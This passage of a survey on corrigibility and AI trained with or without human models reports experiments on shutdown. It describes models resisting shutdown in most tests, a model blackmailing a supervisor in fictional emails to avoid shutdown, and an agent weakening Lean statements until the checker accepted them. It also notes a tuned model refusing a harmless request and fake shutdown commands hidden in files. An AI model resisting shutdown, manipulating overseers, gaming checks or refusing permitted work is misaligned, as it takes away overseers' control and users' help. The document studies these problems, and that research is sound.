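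Thornley, Roman and colleagues (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024) tested this on simple agents collecting coins in gridworlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. They revised the language-model results on 7 October 2026, after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused the original results. The figures below come from their updated summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*.

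In new gridworlds, the agents chose between run lengths fairly randomly. For the run length they chose, they collected 11 to 17 percent more of the available coins than agents with ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the randomness prevented overfitting. Four small language models also learned to randomise between shutdown times in written scenarios, and almost always chose the better piece of work for the time they picked.

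Neutrality carried over less well. When the models could influence their shutdown by giving something up, as in the script example, Qwen3-14B did so in 87 percent of answers after ordinary training and Gemma 4 12B in 98 percent. DReST training reduced these rates to 68 and 93 percent. It had a larger effect when there was little to gain, where Qwen's rate fell from 71 to 45 percent. General randomness can't explain that fall, because it would not take the rate below 50 percent. But these were stated choices in short hypothetical scenarios, and on the main test the models still chose to influence shutdown in most answers.

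Thorstad's main criticism is that choosing at random sacrifices performance. An agent that chooses at random between a report scoring 5 and one scoring 9 averages 7, and this kind of loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count the loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. They accept that this isn't what people usually mean by "useful". Thornley replies that deployed agents will mostly face uncertain shutdown times, and that a neutral agent can then still do its best for each possible length. The researchers plan to test this. They also acknowledge that making POST robust could be as hard as aligning the agent with human preferences, which would make POST a poor safeguard.

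Thornley expects POST to be easier because developers can measure it accurately during training. A clock can record how long an agent ran, and nobody has to judge whether the agent chose well between shutdown times. Thornley's method therefore needs no model of humans for the part of training that concerns shutdown.

### Helping to be corrected

Paul Christiano calls a system "corrigible" if it actively helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay informed about what it is doing. He has argued that a roughly corrigible system will help people make it more corrigible, which would leave designers some room for error. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be a system's only goal, so that no other goal could compete with it.

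A system like this needs a detailed human model. It has to predict what would unpleasantly surprise its overseers so that it can avoid it. It also has to work out what they would count as a mistake, and how to explain it, so that it can help them correct it. A POST agent that noticed a flaw in its own code, by contrast, would have no particular reason to mention it.

Nayebi tries to get some of this behaviour from explicit rules. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

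α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

U₁ is +1 if the agent waits for permission, and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. U₂ penalises changes to people's access to the off switch. U₃ is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise. U₄ is an impact measure based on attainable utility preservation, and U₅ is the ordinary task reward. The weights decrease from U₁ to U₅, so no gain in task reward can make up for acting without permission or lying.

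In the worked example, U₅ is between −10 and 10. The agent can gain at most 20α₅ in task reward by acting without permission, but it loses 2α₁. If α₁ is large enough, the agent always waits, whatever it believes about the overseer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game this holds even if the overseer is irrational or sees less than the agent. For longer tasks, he proves that the probability of unsafe behaviour is limited if the errors in learning the scores are small.

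Nayebi's agent doesn't estimate the overseer's competence, but its results still depend on it. If the overseer errs 90 percent of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 9 = −3, and the agent defers anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would act and get 2 if it knew the error rate. But if the real rate were 10 percent and the robot believed it was 50 percent, it would still act and get 2, whereas deferring would be worth 5. So unconditional deference is better when people are fairly reliable but the agent's model of them is unreliable.

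Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. His guarantee that people benefit requires an overseer who always switches the agent off when the proposed action is worse than stopping, given what the overseer can see.

### Whether language models stop when told to

A power switch doesn't require the agent to understand anything. But people usually use words to stop a language model, and the model has to work out what they mean and which instruction takes priority. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this need for interpretation accounts for some failures to stop.

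Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of tests. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

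Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad notes that their experiment covered a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the instructions might have been ambiguous. They added an explanation of how the models should shut themselves down, and resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. This result weakens the case that these models were trying to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring about deployment, because people who need to stop a system in a hurry won't always write clear instructions.

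Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a much broader test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each model could use a program to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings. Some failures looked like misreadings. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget of text, wrote that it had to apply its fix before the budget ran out. In other cases, models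 explicitly put the task ahead of the request.

These low rates measure only what a model does after a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. The tests also recorded what models said they would do next and didn't check whether anything had shut down.

### Recognising a genuine command

If an agent obeys every request to stop, anyone who can get text in front of it can sabotage it by telling it to stop. When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the second set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 percent. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since the models couldn't tell who had sent the request.

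The researchers then hid fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. If requests aren't signed, a model has to guess from wording and context whether a real operator would have written them. This requires a model of humans, and the seven models' guesses differed widely.

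A signature check replaces this guess with a fixed computation, much as a verifier replaces a human judge. It shows that the sender had the right key, but the sender may have stolen the key or lacked the authority to give the order. An agent could leave those questions to the people who manage the keys. This is probably right for shutdown, since wrongly stopping usually does less harm than wrongly continuing, but it would be risky for commands that tell the agent to resume work or that change its goals.

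The check also doesn't make an agent obey. In the sessions with real developers, 61 percent of the failures came after the program had confirmed that the request was genuine.

### Not manipulating the person at the switch

An agent can also keep running by making sure that nobody wants to press the button. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A system that knew nothing about marriage, shame or reputation couldn't blackmail anyone, though it could still disable a switch.

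Removing the agent's interest in whether it is shut down rules out only some manipulation. An agent with utility indifference gains nothing by changing the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to mislead people for that purpose. But it may still mislead them if this helps with its task. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown, but neutrality doesn't determine whether it will do so when it can without a sacrifice, such as by adding a reassuring remark to a report it has to write anyway.

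Nayebi's honesty score doesn't rule out manipulation either. It measures whether each statement is true, so an agent can get a perfect score while mentioning only the facts that favour its plan. The agent always waits for permission, but it receives the task reward only if the overseer says yes, so it has a reason to be selective. A rule against misleading selections would need a human model that covers what the overseer already believes and what they will conclude.

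Designers could instead use a path-specific objective that gives the agent no credit for changing its overseer's beliefs. But then the agent would also get no credit for telling the overseer about a fault, which is the kind of help Christiano and Harms want. An agent without a human model can still obey a signed command and leave its shutdown switch alone, but its overseer has to find faults without its help.

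## Tasks whose success cannot be defined without human judgment

To find faults in a system's work, an overseer needs a standard for judging it. For some tasks, a computation or a physical measurement provides that standard. For others, the standard is a number that stands in for something people value, and for the rest, it is people's judgment alone. A system without models of humans can do more when the standard depends less on people.

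### Four standards of success

A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Engineers build these networks into computer hardware, where shorter ones cost less. Any network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so a program can check a network for 16 numbers by trying all 65,536 (2^16) lists of 0s and 1s. A system that knew nothing about people could search for shorter networks, and engineers could safely use one without understanding why it works.

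A human-model-free system could learn to design drugs that bind strongly to a target by proposing molecules, receiving binding measurements and improving. Chemists describe binding strength by K, the concentration at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached. At concentration c, the occupied share is c/(c + K), so at 90 nanomolar a drug with a K of 10 nanomolar occupies 90 percent of the target and one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 8 percent. The system could still exploit a faulty test, because some molecules glow at the wavelength the instrument reads and so appear to bind when they don't. A second test that works differently would catch most of these molecules, but neither test measures whether patients would accept the side effects.

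Suppose a health service wants ambulances to reach people quickly, and measures this by average response time. Nine-tenths of its calls come from a town and the rest from villages. One plan reaches the town in 6 minutes and the villages in 30, for an average of 8.4 minutes. Another takes 8 and 15 minutes, for an average of 8.7. A human-model-free system could find both plans and would choose the first. Many people would prefer the second, because half an hour is a long time to wait after a heart attack. The service could add a rule that nobody waits more than 20 minutes, and the system would follow it, but the system could not have inferred that the rule was needed.

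Many courts that hear a claim of self-defence ask whether the force was reasonable, which depends partly on how a reasonable person would have seen the danger. A system without models of humans could work out from the physical evidence how far apart the two people stood, and check that a ruling cites real laws. It couldn't apply the reasonableness test, because that requires judging how an imagined person would think.

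### The specification problem

In the ambulance example, somebody had to turn "reach people quickly" into an average and then notice what the average left out. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this the specification problem, the challenge of specifying the behaviour people want, and only that behaviour, in a complicated setting. Without human models, either people do all the specifying themselves or a system that doesn't model people does it for them.

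Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how the second option could work. To propose the 20-minute limit, a system would have to know that people mind a few very long waits more than the average reflects, and that knowledge is a human model. The first option keeps the system free of human models, but people usually leave something out of an explicit specification, as happened in the CoastRunners boat race.

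A specification written by people contains information about them, as Kumar and Garrabrant observed of abstract puzzles. Someone solving a contest problem in mathematics can reasonably guess that the answer is tidy, that every number in the question matters and that a solution fits the time allowed, although none of this follows from the mathematics. A system trained on thousands of contest problems could learn these habits of the problem-setters without being given any data about people. This would be a very limited model of humans, of little use for manipulating anyone.

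### Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Mathematics gives the cleanest test of the specification problem, because Lean can settle everything except whether the formal statement says what its author meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, as the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 does. In a faithful Lean version, if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y in the set. A second version omits the condition about emptiness, which makes it false, since an empty set has no points. A third reverses the order, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a proof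 of the third version, even though it doesn't imply that the function attains a maximum.

The original sentence doesn't mention empty sets, but mathematicians know that it excludes them. A translator has to know this too, so even here the translator needs a small model of how mathematicians write. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19 percent of one leading system's translations changed the meaning.

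*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The main system was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well-formed statements. Human reviewers examined the 67 of these that two language-model judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 differed in meaning from the textbook. So at least 27 percent of the translations Lean accepted were wrong.

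One of these statements says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's library defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version, but it doesn't contain the identity. The textbook implicitly assumed that all the matrices have inverses. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts can miss such an error or disagree about whether it matters.

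Lean's error messages helped the agent but also raised the number of statements that Lean accepted and the judges failed from 9 to 76. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that Lean accepted, and the judges passed 45 of them. With error messages alone, Lean accepted 203 and the judges passed 127. The agent kept revising each statement until Lean accepted it, and a revision that removes an error can also remove part of the meaning. The pattern resembles the gaming of verifiable rewards, although nobody was training the model.

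Translating a whole research paper creates more chances for error. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on GPT-5.6 Terra, that translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, including the proofs. All 20 translations passed Lean's checks. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the Lean statements with the original papers and judged 21 of 494 unfaithful, or about 4 percent. Thirteen translations had no unfaithful statements, while the worst had 6 out of 24.

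If the system repeatedly failed to prove a statement, it could add an assumption. Sometimes this restored a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, and the experts accepted the addition. In other cases, the system assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. Lean can't distinguish these cases, because doing so requires understanding what the whole paper is meant to show.

Newer models seem to translate textbook statements much more reliably. GPT-5.2, judging alone, passed 83 percent of the one-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own. The textbooks are public, so both newer models may have seen them in training. Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't contradict Kumar and Garrabrant, because these models learned from human writing, which is where a translator finds out what mathematicians leave unsaid.

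### Proofs that people can use

A formal proof of the right statement may still differ from the proof that people read. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factors give −1. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean verified the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

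They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. In one step, the paper limits the size of certain derivatives of a function by using derivatives four orders higher. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives five orders higher, and it uses a different argument. Another step also differs in both its bound and its proof.

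Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check is good evidence that the theorem is true. But mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, and they can't rely on the check to confirm the ideas in the paper.

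On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that without expert review it is hard to tell whether written research-level proofs are correct.

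Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but worried about the proofs that Lean hadn't checked.

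Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of the proof assistant Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Lean can't determine whether a result is relevant or new. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had set its own problems. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a machine can now choose the question, write the proof and have another program check it, though people would still have to decide which answers to read.

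### Turning judgment into a checklist

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on tasks without a definite answer. A rubric lists criteria for a good response and gives points for each. Experts may write it, or a language model may draft it from an expert's answer. Another language model then checks which criteria a response meets, and the total points become the reward.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. A doctor might give a response 10 points for advising urgent care if the baby is under three months old, 5 for asking the baby's age and 3 for using plain language. The doctor might subtract 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 18. A response that meets all three positive criteria but recommends aspirin gets 10/18, or 0.56. A harmless response that only asks the baby's age in plain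 language gets 8/18, or 0.44. Training would favour the dangerous response unless the doctor noticed this and raised the penalty.

As with a written constitution, readers can dispute the details, such as the 8 points for aspirin. But the criteria and points still reflect the doctor's judgment, and the grader needs a model of humans to decide what counts as plain language.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well such graders agree with experts, although they used the grades only for evaluation. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each translation from 0 to 10 under a shared rubric, and a translation passed if Lean accepted it and both models gave it at least 9. This test matched the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly chosen cases (92 percent), while LeanScorer, a grading method from 2025, matched it on 45. When two reviewers agreed, the test matched them about as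 often as the third reviewer did.

These are good results, but the task is unusually precise, and the errors weren't evenly spread. Reviewers confirmed 96 percent of the passes but only 77 to 81 percent of the failures. This matters more as models improve. If a share e of translations is wrong, and the grader fails a share f of the right ones and passes a share m of the wrong ones, the share of its failures that are real errors is

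e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose f and m are both 10 percent. If 300 translations in 1,000 are wrong, the grader fails 270 of them along with 70 correct ones, so 79 percent of the translations it fails are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it fails 9 of them along with 99 correct ones, and the figure drops to 8 percent.

Something like this seems to have happened with the newest models. GPT-5.2 marked 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as wrong, but a review by two other models classed only 4 of these as real errors. That review misses about one error in six, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Lean proofs provide some independent support for the review, since they show that nine pairs of translations were equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. GPT-5.2 gave two nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2.

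According to the review, GPT-5.2 often marked correct translations wrong because they expressed the statement in an unusual way. A model trained on these grades would probably still be learning to write what GPT-5.2 accepts long after it had learned to translate correctly.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

Research is harder to judge than a translation because there is no original to compare it with. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives its reviewers a rubric with scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality. In 2014 and 2021, it tested how consistently they apply it, each time by sending a set of papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

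To get a better judgment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

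The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and writing that obscured what the agents had done.

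The agents' first ideas were close to the original researchers' own, but the agents gave up on these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

A second copy of the model graded each of the agents' drafts using the NeurIPS rubric and never recommended acceptance. In its final reviews, it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

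Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviews might be good enough to train on, since they correctly rejected bad work. But the experiment included no good paper, so the reviewer may simply reject everything, in which case a model could learn nothing from its reviews.

The sample is tiny, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but both models have since been superseded. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in a year, and is more useful as an example of how far a project can get on its checkable parts and still fail.

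### Whether people can cut tasks into checkable parts

Some developers expect that most valuable work can be divided into parts that a program can check. They can point to experiments, listed by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In each case the agents had a fixed metric to improve. The agents were language models and so contained models of humans, but the feedback didn't need one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the research at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving metrics like these.

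The objection is that choosing which parts to check also requires human judgment. The two rejected papers would have passed checks that their code ran and that other people could reproduce their results. A program could have rejected them for exceeding the nine-page limit, but that wasn't what was wrong with the research. The important question was whether the data gave the ideas a fair test, and nobody has a program that can answer it.

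Both views can be right about different tasks, because tasks differ in how often someone has to make this judgment. For a theorem, an expert can inspect the formal statement once, and a system can then search for a proof indefinitely. The health service can set its 20-minute limit once and use it for years, until something changes. In research, someone has to specify the task again after each failed experiment, deciding what to try next and what would count as an answer. The agents did worst at this kind of work. For the self-defence ruling, the checkable parts don't include the question the court has to decide.

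People can keep making these judgments for a system that doesn't model humans, but then the work can go only as fast as people can judge it. Each of Paper2Lean's 20 translated papers needed two expert readers, while OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day.

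## What language models lose and gain without human feedback

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, has had no human feedback but still contains a model of humans, because people wrote the text. Conversely, the simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of its behavior, without training on any human text.

| | Learned from human text | Learned without human text |
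|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | InstructGPT | Backflip robot |
| **No human feedback** | GPT-3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaZero |

Most experiments on what is lost without human feedback compare language models in the left-hand column, all of which contain detailed models of humans. Only systems in the bottom right-hand cell come close to having no human models, and very few of those are language models.

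### What feedback added to GPT-3

A base model often doesn't answer questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists what it may do instead, such as repeating the question, adding more questions or giving background information. These are all plausible ways for a web page to continue.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of the raters were contractors who had also supplied the training data, but they judged answers to prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

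Those ratings measure approval, which is what the training rewarded, but InstructGPT also did better on other tests. In tasks such as summarising a text, it added information that wasn't in the text 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On a standard test of truthfulness, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It didn't improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

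Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but in only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap falls from ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, to ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9, so the examples closed about half the gap without further training.

The source of the training examples also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3, each on a large public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Against a common baseline, these models won 27 and 30 percent of comparisons, while InstructGPT won 73 percent. Most of the public tasks, such as classification, had answers that were easy to score, whereas customers mostly wanted the model to write something.

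### How much of the difference is style

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 example conversations. The result, LIMA, did surprisingly well against ChatGPT. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing a tuned model, meaning one with further training after pretraining, with its base model. At each position in the tuned model's answers, they checked how the base model ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or in refusals. Words that carried facts, such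 as the name of a dog breed, usually matched.

These percentages understate the effect of tuning. The base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written, so it didn't have to generate the beginning itself. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the base model's top three. If one of them is "cannot" at the start of a refusal, it determines most of what follows.

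The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour from base models by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers in front of each question, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded most of the answers from 1 to 5. Meta's Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a plain prompt and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of Meta's version trained on human feedback. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did: 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B, and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama 2 70B.

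URIAL needs no feedback on the model that uses it, but it relies on feedback given to other models. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the lists, friendly openings and safety warnings typical of ChatGPT, and adapted their instructions from Meta's tuned model. They suggest that ChatGPT writes lists because of its reward model. The prompt therefore reflects some of what raters liked, and the base model can use the prompt because it was trained on so much human writing.

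*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested URIAL on more models. On the first question of a conversation, base models prompted with URIAL came close to their tuned versions but matched them in only two cases, both of which Lin and colleagues had already reported. On the follow-up question, they did significantly worse, possibly because the examples contained no follow-ups.

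*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis precise by measuring a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, when the program can use the pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes could be enough. With pretraining alone, good performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but after later training less than a kilobyte was enough.

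A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which is relevant to Shah's argument that useful systems need a lot of information about what people want. If a model already has most of that information from human text, very little has to come from feedback. A system without human text would have to get all of it some other way.

The hypothesis doesn't cover everything tuning does. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened directly on models at different stages of training. Later training largely preserved the models' internal representation of a text but changed how they used it to answer a question. The change began in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgments as well as their wording.

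### A model that learned to reason from right answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how far a base model can get without people rating its answers or showing it how to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a 671-billion-parameter base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer one point for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and result between the required markers.

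The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only 4 are correct. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and at the start that ability comes from human text.

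The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human contestant's score. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait", although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.

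The model's ways of reasoning may still have come from people. DeepSeek-AI notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could select from this what succeeded. Some of the web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned indirectly from models trained with human feedback, although nobody intended this.

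*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that the same approach improved a range of smaller open models. It also found that first training a model on example solutions may limit the reasoning it develops later. DeepSeek-AI had skipped that stage out of the same concern, arguing that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model needs to learn.

### What DeepSeek added to make it usable

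DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. The model also did poorly on writing and general questions. DeepSeek-AI therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages.

In the first stage, the base model learned from thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. The second stage again used rewards computed by a program, and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. The third stage used about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of writing, role-playing and other general tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research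 Trajectories* (2026).

The last stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model, and the safety model on answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model being trained learned to exploit them with longer use.

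| Model | AIME 2024 | Following explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The repairs barely changed the AIME score. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science (71.5 percent against 75.8) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). So for problems with definite answers, omitting human feedback did little harm to performance and may even have improved it.

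The other two columns show what DeepSeek-R1-Zero lacked. AlpacaEval scores depend partly on style, but IF-Eval uses programs to check simple requirements, such as a minimum number of words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero failed more than half of IF-Eval's prompts, so it probably lacked more than polish. However, it had trained almost entirely on reasoning problems, and a developer could also use a program to reward following explicit instructions. The final jump on AlpacaEval may overstate the benefit of preference training, because DeepSeek-AI had collected its comparisons using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a similar test.

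### Newer models trained the same way

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a trillion-parameter base model. After the first stage of training, the model scored 89.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 71.2 percent for a model about a tenth of the size. After further stages, it scored about 93 percent on the 2026 AIME. Of the eight leading models the paper lists for comparison, seven scored between about 95 and 98 percent and one about 90.

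To reduce rambling without human corrections, the researchers had the trained model solve each problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution and had the model remove anything redundant. They then trained the original base model on the results. The final model divided its work into labelled steps without a specific reward for doing so. On contest problems that it and four other models all solved, it used fewer than half as many tokens as the others.

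An AI judge rated the model's reasoning as easier to follow than that of the same four models. People would need to confirm this, since AI judges' preferences can differ from people's. But the result suggests that training without human ratings need not produce reasoning as unreadable as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The model could edit its own work because it had learned from human text what a clear solution looks like.

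Human feedback also returned indirectly. As the problems got harder, correct answers could take many forms, and fixed rules could no longer match them reliably. Tang and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. That model had been post-trained to follow instructions, although its task depended little on taste.

### What feedback takes away

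Feedback can also make models worse in some ways, which developers call an alignment tax. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction back into its training. Lin and colleagues found that one tuned model could no longer supply the fact that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, although its base model could. Another tuned model refused a harmless request for a twist in a murder mystery.

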